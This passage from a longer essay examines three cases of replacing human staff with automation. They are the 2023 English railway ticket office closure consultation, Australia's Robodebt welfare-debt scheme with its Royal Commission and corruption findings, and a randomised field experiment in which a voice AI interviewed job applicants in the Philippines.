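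The test does not cover job losses. It also does not cover the combined effect of closing nearly every office at once, because each station is a separate case. Transport Focus told MPs that it was dealing with 860 individual consultations, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Once an office has closed, there are no opening hours left to regulate, so a company could later remove the staff from the platform without consulting anyone under these rules. Many respondents expected companies to do this.

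### What passengers said the counters did

The two watchdogs received about 750,000 responses. Of the 585,178 that went to Transport Focus, 721 supported the plan, according to its *Ticket office consultation* (2023). These numbers are a poor measure of how many passengers would have lost out, because they count responses, not people. Some people wrote about several stations, and two campaigns, one by the RMT rail union, generated large numbers of template messages. The responses were much more useful as a description of the work ticket office staff do.

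Many people went to the counter for advice on fares. A passenger quoted in London TravelWatch's *Ticket Office Closure Consultation Report* (2023) could easily pay for a trip into London by card, but could not work out the cheapest tickets for two adults and two children going to Southend. Going online did not always help, because some rail websites advertised a "cheapest fare" in the London area that was higher than the Oyster or contactless fare. Another passenger travelled free within London and needed tickets from the city's outer fare boundary, which the machines did not sell.

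Staff also opened the toilets, waiting rooms and lifts at many stations, took cash and explained what to do when a train was cancelled. Disabled passengers went to the counter for help. The London Assembly (2023) pointed out in a letter that it was the only designated place in the station with a hearing loop, which sends sound directly to a hearing aid. The counter also let blind passengers know they were dealing with staff, a use few people would think to put in a job description. A stranger who offers to help with a bank card on the concourse may be a thief.

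The companies changed their plans a good deal in response:

| Work at the counter | Replacement in the revised plans | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on fares | Staff near the ticket machines | Fares were as complicated as before |
| Tickets that machines don't sell | Portable machines for staff | Some were awkward or lacked certain tickets |
| Taking cash | Staff who accept cash at many stations | Some stations still had gaps |
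| Opening toilets, lifts and waiting rooms | Current staffing hours at most stations | A minority would still have had shorter hours |
| A known place to ask for help | A "Welcome Point" in each station | Nobody had tried one |
| Reassurance | Staff in view on the concourse | Companies could cut them later |

Somebody else could do most of this work, just as a hotel that replaces Sutherland's doorman can have the front desk hail taxis. Simpler fares and better machines would remove much of the need for advice. A lone traveller at night would still want somebody there for reassurance, even if the machine sold every ticket perfectly, but that person doesn't have to sit behind a window. London TravelWatch thought that staff in the open might make some passengers feel safer, and Transport Focus supported, in principle, moving clerks out of some offices. The watchdogs' objections were more about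 whether there would be enough staff, whether they would know enough, and whether passengers could find them.

### Star and Strauss on invisible work

*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), by the American sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, is the best-known account of how such work goes unnoticed. Star and Strauss argued that the visibility of work depends on the indicators people use to see it, such as a finished object or a completed form, so whoever chooses the indicators largely decides what counts as work.

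Their paper describes several ways work can go unseen. An employer can treat the worker as if absent, as many have treated domestic servants. People can also see the worker but regard much of the work as background. Nursing is the main example, since people on a ward notice the injections but take the watching and comforting for granted. Managers can also divide up money and staff using figures taken from the workplace, without seeing the work itself.

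Ticket offices fit this last description well. Andy Mellors, Avanti's managing director, told the Transport Committee that the company measured sales but that he knew of no way to capture other queries. He had spent time with the clerks and had seen that a significant proportion of their conversations concerned tickets people had already bought, but he had no figure for this work to compare with the 12%. Richard Allan, Chiltern's managing director, described a clerk called Anna who knew her regular customers' car registrations by heart and printed their parking tickets while they ran for the train. Chiltern planned to keep its staffing hours, so Anna might have carried on doing this from a reception desk, but a company that looked only at ticket sales would not have known she did it.

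Star and Strauss also described articulation work, the effort of getting things back on track when events upset the plan. On the railway this means rerouting a family after a cancellation, or finding a taxi for someone who has missed the last train. A job description can mention "dealing with disruption", but it can't list the tasks in advance because each disruption differs.

Star and Strauss did not think that making work visible was always good for the people who do it. Nurses in Iowa had drawn up a detailed classification of nursing tasks, partly to win recognition for that work, and Star and Strauss saw that managers could use such a list to monitor nurses and ration their time. Ticket clerks would face the same risk if they logged every question. A company could use the totals to defend their jobs, or it could set a target of two minutes a question and pass the most common ones to a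 machine.

### Who was still at the counter

A share of sales can fall by most of its value without any change in the number of people who depend on a clerk. Suppose that six of every 100 tickets go to passengers who could not manage without one:

| Per 100 tickets | Mid-1990s | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold at the counter | 82 | 12 |
| To people who need a clerk (assumed) | 6 | 6 |
| To people who could buy elsewhere | 76 | 6 |
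| Share of counter customers who need a clerk | 7% | 50% |

Sales at the counter fall by 85%, and all the customers who leave are people who can buy tickets another way. Closing the office in 2022 would therefore strand as many people as closing it in the 1990s. The remaining customers are, on average, far more dependent on the office.

The figure of six is an assumption, and the companies could not supply the real one. Gavin Newlands, an MP on the committee, asked three managing directors who their counter customers were. Allan offered to send a breakdown later. David Horne of LNER described people who could buy tickets in other ways but wanted help and reassurance because the fares were too complicated. Moorhead did have one relevant figure, which was that holders of the Disabled Persons Railcard, a discount card, bought about 20% of their tickets at counters, compared with 7% for all passengers.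 He mentioned it because more than half of the cardholders' tickets were digital, which he took as a good sign. It was a good sign for the cardholders who bought digital tickets, and some disabled people find it a relief not to queue.

Many other counter customers probably didn't much need a clerk. The day before the hearing, Allan watched people in the High Wycombe ticket office make simple purchases, some of which a machine could have handled. If only one ticket in 100 went to someone who needed a clerk, the share in the last row would be 8% instead of 50%.

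The companies' figure of 99% doesn't settle whether the offices can close, because it measures whether a machine or website sells a ticket, not whether the customer can use it. The RNIB, a charity for blind and partially sighted people, found that only 3% of people with sight loss could use a ticket machine without problems, and 58% found it impossible. In London TravelWatch's research, one person in six reported being unable to buy a ticket because they lacked a smartphone or internet connection, or couldn't use one.

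Transport Focus surveyed 4,156 of the people who had responded to the consultation. Almost half were over 65, and a fifth had a long-term condition that limited what they could do. They were therefore a poor sample of passengers in general, but probably a better sample of the people who still used the counter. Some, however, opposed the closures for other reasons.

The companies kept their business case confidential, but a rough calculation gives the loss to these passengers that would have cancelled the saving. An MP at the hearing, Grahame Morris, put the planned redundancies at about 2,300. Assuming each post cost £40,000 a year, the annual saving would be £92 million. Moorhead said the railway had issued 170 million tickets since the consultation opened ten weeks earlier. Counters sold 7% of them, or about 62 million a year at that rate. An average loss of about £1.50 per counter ticket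 would therefore cancel the saving, or somewhat more, since a few of those counters were to stay open. If one counter customer in ten gave up a £15 journey, the lost fares alone would wipe out the saving. If one in 100 did, the railway would still be well ahead, and the question would be whether that passenger's loss was acceptable.

### Whether staff on platforms could help more people

The companies replied that a clerk waiting behind glass is no use to someone struggling with a suitcase or a machine. Horne called counter staff "under-utilised". At Glasgow Central, Avanti planned to cut about 27 staff to 17 or 18, so each remaining person would have to help at least 50% more people to keep the total the same. That is quite possible. If the clerks spent 40% of their time with customers, for example, the smaller team would need to spend a little over 60%.

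The Rail Delivery Group promised more staff "out in stations", but clerks in ticket offices did not count towards this, so a company could keep the promise while employing fewer people. At Stoke-on-Trent, Avanti proposed to cut specialist ticket help from about 14 hours a day to under nine. Other staff would have stayed until the last train, but they would have known less about tickets.

The two arguments for the plan also conflicted, because the saving came from cutting staff and the better service depended on keeping them. When most of the companies restored their staffing hours to answer the objections, they gave up part of the saving but published no new figures. The Rail Delivery Group said the Department for Transport had reviewed the business case. London TravelWatch asked for at least the net benefit and the time needed to recover the costs. When it received neither, it objected on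 cost as well as service.

The companies could have tested much of their claim by having clerks at a sample of stations record the purpose and length of every conversation for a fortnight. Managers would have learned how busy the clerks were and what they spent their time on. The department had already asked each company, in its guidance, to set out the kinds of non-sales transaction at its stations. Horne pointed out that staff logged requests for help from disabled passengers in a shared system, so the railway was able to count this kind of work.

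Chiltern had also converted a traditional ticket office at Aylesbury to an open layout, and Avanti had an open-plan office at Birmingham International. Data on waiting times and requests for help before and after such a conversion would have been useful evidence. Chiltern's other examples, Oxford Parkway and Bicester Village, were weaker because it had built both with open layouts from the start and Bicester serves a busy shopping outlet.

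The companies could have run a proper trial by picking 200 similar stations, converting a random 100 and comparing the two groups for a year. It would have been useful to measure how many people each member of staff helped, how long passengers took to find a member of staff, whether passengers paid more than the cheapest fare, and how many journeys disabled railcard holders made. Counting those journeys matters because people who stop travelling don't fill in satisfaction surveys, just as the Klarna customers who gave up on a dispute did not write again.

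Moorhead opposed a pilot because, in the rail industry, "there are lots of reasons not to do things" when a change is made piece by piece. He may well have been right, but the companies could have guarded against endless delay by agreeing with the watchdogs beforehand which results would lead to a wider closure. The Ticketing and Settlement Agreement has a clause on experimental changes, under which a company notifies the government at the start and reports back after 12 to 18 months. The clause is part of the rules on minor changes, so it may not cover closing an office. The required report covers only opening hours and the range of tickets sold, not the staff's other work.

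### Objection, withdrawal and the rules since

On 31 October 2023, both watchdogs objected to every proposal. Transport Focus accepted the 12% figure and thought some companies, such as Great Western Railway, had met most of its criteria. But it wanted trials of the Welcome Points, targets for queues at machines and published measures of service before any office closed. The same day, the government told the companies to withdraw their proposals. Mark Harper, the Transport Secretary, said the proposals did not meet "the high thresholds set by ministers", according to Railway Technology.

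Politics may explain the retreat as well as the test does. In September the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was still defending the closures by saying that counters sold "only one in 10 tickets", according to the Morning Star. No company referred its plan to Harper for a decision, so he never had to rule on whether a saving alone could meet the test.

Even so, the consultation was more effective than Commonwealth Bank's consultation with its staff. It took place before the companies had closed anything, and the watchdogs could formally object to proposals, not just comment on them. But it had serious weaknesses. The public originally had 21 days to respond, which the companies later extended to about eight weeks. Some companies were reluctant to publish their assessments of the effect on disabled people and did so only in the second week. The companies changed their plans so much that the watchdogs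 judged versions the public had not commented on. The 750,000 responses also did not show how many people needed a clerk. Counting those people for two weeks would have been a better way to find out.

The government is now moving the train companies into public ownership under a new body, Great British Railways. The consultation rules still apply, and Transport Focus (2026) republished the same two-part test in March. That month Mather (2026), a junior transport minister, told Parliament in *Great British Railways* that operators should keep their current ticket office hours, but that the government was considering whether the agreement needed changes. Twelve days later Mather added that any change would need wider industry agreement.

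Nobody has promised that counters will go on selling everything. When an MP asked whether ticket offices would sell all fares, Mather (2025), in *Railways*, replied only that the new body would use "all available channels". In March 2026, 88% of tickets were digital, according to Mather's *Railways* (2026). The other 12%, about 15 million tickets, includes paper ones from machines, so counters probably sold less than that. The Rail Delivery Group calls the decline irreversible.

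Mather (2026) was asked in June 2026 how the government was making ticket offices more accessible to people with sight loss, and in *Railway Stations* cited the accessible travel policies that each operator has to write. The companies had offered the same policies in 2023 as a safeguard after the planned closures. London TravelWatch judged them weaker than the existing rules, because the regulator only consults the watchdogs on those policies and the watchdogs have no formal power to object.

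## Robodebt and the removal of officials from Australian welfare checks

In 2015 the Australian government approved a plan to automate the recovery of welfare debts. Unlike the English train companies, which had to consult passengers before closing any ticket office, it did not first consult anyone outside government who spoke for welfare recipients. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran until 2019, when the government conceded in court that its method could not prove a debt. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of what happened.

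### From a phone call to an automatic debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared those earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as a single total for the year. For decades, officials had compared the two sets of records and looked into mismatches.

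Each year officials picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records before the department could raise a debt. When nobody could supply those records, the officer sometimes spread the total income evenly over the period, a method called income averaging, often after the recipient agreed that the result was about right.

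Robodebt replaced this with an almost entirely automatic process:

1. A computer compared the tax office's figure with what the recipient had declared.
2. If they differed, the department wrote to the recipient, who had to go online to confirm or correct the employer's figure.
3. If the recipient did not reply, agreed with the figure or could not document another one, the system divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported.
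4. Wherever the average exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment, and the department could add a 10% penalty.
5. The department deducted the debt from current benefits or demanded repayment. It could also use debt collectors and seize tax refunds.

Averaging, previously a last resort, became the default. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact, partly because the letters concerned benefits from years earlier and went to old addresses. Some who did reply confirmed their annual income total because it was correct, but had not been warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

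The full launch in September 2016 raised the volume to 20,000 letters a week, the number of files officers used to review in a year. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

### How averaging invents a debt

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job and lawfully claims benefit from January to June. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, and the employer reports only the total for the year. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights:

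| | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the worker declared to Centrelink | None needed | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared earnings per fortnight | None | A$1,000 |

Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut it by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the worker appears to owe A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty. The worker actually owes nothing, and old payslips would prove it, but Centrelink's website told people to keep payslips for only six months, while the letters went back as far as five years.

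Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and it would have worked here if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job. But many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

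Robodebt also had ordinary software faults, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer appeared under two names. Better software could have removed those faults, but it could not have made averaging accurate, because an annual total does not show which fortnights a person worked. More detailed pay data could have solved that problem, and officials already knew in 2015 that employers would soon report pay to the tax office in enough detail to assess each fortnight exactly.

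### Savings, reviews and staff time

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, quotes emails in which officials argued for it. In November 2014 a Human Services manager wrote that the department had 260,000 mismatches for one tax year and enough staff to review about 30,000. The proposal covered 866,857 mismatches from three earlier years, which would have taken those staff about 29 years. Officials first estimated gross savings of A$1.2 billion, then lowered the estimate to A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 a review.

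Like the British estimate of £45 billion, the savings depended on an untested assumption about a very large number of cases. The Royal Commission noted that a mismatch need not mean an overpayment, and that officers had probably already recovered most of the money by reviewing the 20,000 most suspicious files each year. When the department's staff tried averaging on data for 2010–11, it produced a debt in 94% of cases, but only 13% of all its compliance reviews in 2013–14 had ended in a debt. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes many kinds of review, but the gap was a good reason to check a few hundred averaged debts against payslips before launch.

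Mistakes by an automated system usually reduce the saving in a business case, but Robodebt's mistakes increased it, because a false debt counted as money recovered if the person paid. The warehouse worker's A$5,850 would have counted as a saving in the department's figures.

The criteria left out the legal rule that entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income, and they included no standard of proof for a debt. They also omitted the value of speaking to an officer and the harm to people wrongly accused of owing money. Some people learned of their debt from a debt collector, and newspapers reported a young man's suicide. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

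### How the warnings dropped out of the proposal

Officials and lawyers raised most of these problems before Cabinet approved the scheme. In July 2014 a Human Services lawyer worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. The director developing the idea told a colleague that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, objected more strongly. In November 2014 its policy staff advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, that some debts would be too high and that nobody could defend them before a tribunal. They added that Human Services already had the power to ask employers for the missing information. In December a Social Services lawyer agreed that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but nobody told Human Services before Christmas.

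Social Services sent its objections in writing on 20 January 2015, and the two departments discussed them by telephone two days later. Andrew Whitecross of Social Services said averaging could not prove an overpayment in any particular fortnight. By his account, Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of the proposal, did not dispute this. Withnell said his department lacked the staff to collect the missing information and could not reach the A$1.2 billion if it left out the small discrepancies.

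That afternoon Withnell deleted the references to averaging and to the need for new legislation from the description of the plan. The director who had dismissed the lawyer's suggestion also stopped a colleague from asking the department's lawyers whether averaging was allowed. "I think we are very safe," he wrote. After Social Services objected again, Human Services restored the warning about legislation but not the reference to averaging. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed the brief containing that warning on 20 February.

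A week later Withnell told Social Services officials that a revised plan would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had the Cabinet proposal edited to replace a sentence about spreading income equally across fortnights with one stating that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed". The proposal's checklist now listed the plan as needing no legislation, yet the number of reviews was still 866,857. In early March Social Services asked Human Services to correct the checklist, but Human Services did not, and a Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

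Some of those involved may have believed the plan was lawful. Two of its designers thought a section of the Social Security Act permitted averaging. Government lawyers cleared the proposal on 6 March, but their clearance covered only the government's constitutional power to spend the money. Withnell and his superior, Malisa Golightly, knew of a safer option. In January he had told her that officials could do the reviews "using the existing arrangements – just at a higher cost", and she suggested keeping that "up our sleeve".

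The omission in Robodebt differs from those at Klarna and the railway, where managers had no measure of what they might lose. The Cabinet form had a box for the missing criterion, the legal test, and officials filled it in wrongly. Meeting that test would have meant paying officers to check evidence, which would have removed much of the saving.

### Warnings after the launch

The objections continued once the letters had gone out:

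| Date | Who objected | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister about false debts | Ministers defended the scheme and denied that the system had changed |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was lawful | Social Services supplied new advice in favour of averaging and a false account of the 2014 advice |
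| Several occasions | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone was not proof | Human Services corrected those cases and kept using averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the law did not permit the method | Social Services never had the draft completed or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove one recipient's debt | Human Services recalculated the debt as zero to avoid a ruling, but sought further advice |
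| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped raising debts on that basis in November |

The tribunal decisions show why a right of appeal was a weak check on an automatic system. An appeal could correct one debt, but the same rule was producing thousands more, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated a debt, which people needed to understand before they could challenge it.

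The Ombudsman's April 2017 report made matters worse because it concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available, and ministers cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

### What the scheme saved and cost

The government expected the package of measures, most of it Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

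The government lost money by running the scheme and winding it up, since the refunds only gave back money it should never have taken. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten quotes the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million in total and A$565 million net. Part of the expense was for temporary workers, whom Human Services had to bring in in large numbers to deal with enquiries because the online system worked so badly. These workers answered complaints instead of checking evidence.

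People who had received false debts also sued. A first settlement in 2020 led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants later appealed against it because further evidence led them to believe it was unfair. In September 2025 the government agreed to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation and the costs of the case and of distributing the money, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). The Federal Court approved it in June 2026. The second settlement and the Royal Commission's estimate of net costs together bring the scheme's loss to about A$1.1 billion, roughly what officials had told Cabinet it would save.

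The people affected are still waiting for the compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the expected dates as October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 onwards for people who want an individual assessment.

### What happens to an official's judgement

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, describes the kind of work that Robodebt removed. Welfare workers, teachers and police officers apply general rules to people whose circumstances the rule-makers could not fully foresee. They have some discretion over how to act, and because they make many decisions with little supervision, those decisions become the policy that the public experiences.

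An officer who rang the warehouse worker and learned that the job had ended in December could have closed the file. The law required that result, so closing it would not have been a favour. Much of an officer's discretion in these checks lay in deciding whether the evidence was good enough and whom to ask for more.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how this discretion passed from the officials who handled cases to the people who translated the law into software. Their examples included student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials who had once decided each case began to fill in computer forms that steered their decisions. Eventually the computer made the decisions, and staff mainly maintained it or answered questions from the public. One choice by a designer could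 then settle thousands of cases, and neither a court nor parliament was likely to examine that choice beforehand.

Under Robodebt, whoever decided that a recipient's silence was enough to justify averaging their income had more influence than any officer had ever had. But in an early version of the scheme in 2015, staff handled the cases by hand, and they too relied on the tax office's figures when people did not reply. Having an official involved therefore did not in itself protect recipients. Some rules now require human review of automated decisions, but a reviewer who could not ask an employer for payslips or drop a debt would have made little difference.

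Discretion can also be arbitrary, as Lipsky and others described. Overworked officials ration their time, favour easy cases and fall back on stereotypes. One officer might give a recipient an extra month to find payslips while a colleague refuses the same request. The old Australian checks were also uneven because officers investigated about 20,000 people a year, and most others with a mismatch heard nothing. A program applies the same rule to everybody and leaves a record, so auditors can find every case that a bad rule affected. Tracing 381,000 people through officers' handwritten notes would have been much harder.

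But treating identical records identically is fair only if the records contain the facts that matter. Suppose a second worker also earned A$26,000, but worked all year at A$1,000 a fortnight and claimed benefit from January to June without declaring any earnings. This worker does owe A$5,850. Robodebt would have given both workers the same debt, because their employers reported the same total and both had declared no earnings. A call to each employer would have shown when each worker earned the money.

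With a reliable record of pay for each fortnight, a program could tell them apart too, probably more consistently than officers. Human Services could then have automated the calculation lawfully. Some recipients would still have needed a person to explain the debt, agree a repayment plan or notice that they were in distress. The Royal Commission recommended more social workers and more face-to-face help for them.

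### Responsibility and reform

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell, by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed the departments' shortcomings for Morrison's failure to realise that their advice was misleading.

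The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. A criminal court could not use key admissions they had made during the investigation, and the other evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The recommendations on Cabinet proposals address the 2015 failure most directly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, separately from any change needed to authorise the spending. It also recommended that officials attach any legal advice on that question and record whether the government's own solicitors agree with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out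 the recommendations on the budget process. Under such a rule, the Social Services advice would have gone to Cabinet with the proposal, and an official could not have removed it by ticking "no".

Progress on automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework for them, with a clear route to appeal, plain explanations on departments' websites and publication of the rules that the software applies. It also suggested a body to audit such systems for fairness. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024. Under a change to the Privacy Act that year, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026 that they use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. A recipient could learn from such a policy that a program was involved, but not how it had calculated a debt,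 such as by dividing a year's pay by 26.

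## An experiment that let a machine hold job interviews

Between March and June 2025 the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions had an AI interview thousands of applicants by phone for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, while its recruiters decided whom to hire. Applicants still had a conversation, whereas Robodebt had replaced an official's phone call with a calculation. PSG chose at random which applicants the AI would interview, so it had the fair comparison that Klarna and Commonwealth Bank lacked. The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) report in *Voice AI in Firms* that applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to get an offer, to start work and to be there a month later.

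### Who asked and who decided

The jobs paid $280 to $435 a month and consisted of helping customers of large American and European companies. PSG received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 of them eligible. It assigned about 60% of these to an AI interviewer, 20% to a human recruiter and 20% to a choice between the two.

The AI was a voice agent, a program that turns speech into text, composes a reply with a language model and speaks it aloud. At the start of each call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would review the interview and make the decision. The agent and the recruiters worked from the same guide of up to 14 topics, starting with where applicants lived and which shifts they could work, then their plans and experience, and finally details of the job. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and reasoning, and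 a recruiter considered the result alongside the recording and transcript.

Recruiters judged the interviews they held themselves, while other recruiters, who had taken no part in the conversation, judged the AI's interviews. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer listen to the recording and judge it. A fourth group, interviewed by one recruiter and judged by another, would have shown how much.

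### Offers, starts and the first month

Jabarian and Henkel compared the two groups that had no choice of interviewer, 53,660 applications in all:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | +12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | +17% |

The numbers are large enough to rule out chance, but the size of the gain in one-month retention is less certain. A rough calculation from the counts puts it between 8% and 28%. The figures include everyone assigned to the AI, even people who refused to talk to it.

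Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher, mostly by giving two points out of three where they might have given one. If they were being more lenient, the extra recruits should have been quicker to leave, but about 82% of the people who started work were still there a month later, whether a person or the AI had interviewed them. (Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that those who started were 6% more likely to stay if the AI had interviewed them, but the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, many of whom never turned up for work.) The latest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

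Of the 173 PSG recruiters who predicted the results, 61% thought the AI's interviews would be worse. 48% thought fewer of its recruits would stay, and only 13% thought more would. Kathryn, the Commonwealth Bank worker, had also underestimated a chatbot.

PSG supplied the data, and after the study Jabarian took an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist. The researchers had registered the study in advance, which limited anyone's ability to pick out flattering results.

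### Slower reviews and a small saving

The AI did not speed up hiring. The typical person who applied online and got a job heard from the AI within 0.3 days, compared with 0.5 days for a recruiter. Applicants interviewed by the AI then waited 6.7 days for a decision instead of 2.6, because the backlog had moved from the interviews to the reviews. It took 22 days to get from application to first day at work with the AI and 19 without, a gap that could just about be chance.

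The saving per interview was also small. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a recruiter's interview costs $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview costs from $1.30 to $3.03. At the lowest price the AI saves $1.18 per interview, so it takes 8,475 interviews to recover a $10,000 set-up fee. At the highest price the AI costs more than a recruiter, and the fee is never recovered. The comparison leaves out the time recruiters spend reviewing AI interviews. If a review takes about half as long as holding an interview, it cancels the $1.18 saving.

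Better recruitment could matter more than the saving on interviews. Over 1,000 interviews, the AI saved $1,180, or $1.18 each, and led to eight more hires who stayed a month. PSG would gain more from those workers than from the cheaper interviews if each was worth more than about $150 to it, roughly two weeks' pay.

### What the transcripts suggest

Jabarian and Henkel had transcripts for 34,109 applications and used a language model to sort them. The typical AI interview covered nine topics, and the typical human interview covered five. Half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. In the interviews that recruiters held, applicants did better when the conversation had more turns and when they used a richer vocabulary. They did worse when they mostly murmured agreement or asked a lot of questions. The AI's interviews had more of the features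 associated with offers and fewer of those associated with rejections.

An invented example shows how this could improve hiring. Two equally suitable people apply, and neither can work nights. One recruiter asks about shifts and turns the first applicant down. Another, running late, skips the question, and the second applicant gets an offer, learns about the night shifts in training and leaves. PSG had 131 recruiters, so such differences would have been common. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) call the AI's advantage "controlled variance", meaning that it adapts to each applicant but covers mostly the same topics every time. They expect this to help most where an employer has many people holding the same kind of conversation.

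The topic count overstates the AI's advantage, though. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI ended only 7% that way. In such cases, stopping after three topics can be sensible. The number of topics also no longer predicted offers once Jabarian and Henkel controlled for test scores and other differences, although whether the interview was comprehensive still did.

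Even so, the experiment shows that a human conversation is not always better. The interview was short, followed a guide and served mainly to collect facts for a decision. It left little room for what Pugh calls connective labour, and the recruiters' individuality was partly a source of error. The result may not carry over to longer or less structured interviews. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

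### What applicants chose

Applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI 78% of the time, partly because it could ring at any hour. *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast about the study, gives scheduling as the likely reason. PSG also had the AI ring online applicants who had not replied to the invitation, and the AI described how it worked before asking them to choose. But 69% of the people who came to a recruitment centre, where a recruiter asked them to choose, also picked the AI, so some people evidently preferred it even with a person in front of them.

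In a survey afterwards, the two groups were about equally willing to recommend PSG to a friend (8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one). Applicants found the AI less natural. In the AI group, 3.3% felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. That is an important difference if it holds up, but only 22 people in the human group reported discrimination. Just 14% of those invited completed the survey, and applicants who disliked the AI enough to hang up may well have ignored it.

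Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in English, so employers can infer something about applicants from the choice. In a follow-up, summarised in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens when employers use that information. If employers ignore the choice, applicants gain and firms hire more poorly matched people. If employers count it without telling anyone, weaker applicants do worse than if their interviewer had been assigned at random. Somebody who picked the AI only because it could ring after a late shift would also be penalised.

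### What three months at one firm could not show

Applicants also use an interview to judge the employer. PSG's applicants rated the AI and the recruiters about equally on knowledge of the company and the role, and they accepted offers at similar rates (92% after an AI interview and 94% after a human one). But they asked the AI fewer questions. Jabarian and Henkel count this in the AI's favour, because applicants who asked more questions in human interviews tended to get fewer offers. Asking how to get home after a night shift doesn't raise an applicant's score, but the answer may decide whether the job is bearable. Nobody tested what applicants knew about the job after the call, and a month is a short time for finding out. In American call centres, as many as 60% of workers leave within a year.

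The study also came too early to show what happens to the recruiters' skill. They went on holding interviews throughout, which kept them in practice for judging the AI's recordings. If the AI took every call, new recruiters would have to judge conversations of a kind they had never held, much like the operators in Bainbridge's account of automation. Recruiters already seemed to rely less on interviews they had not held themselves. Among applicants who came in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by ten percentage points when the recruiter had held the interview and by about seven when the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the English test.

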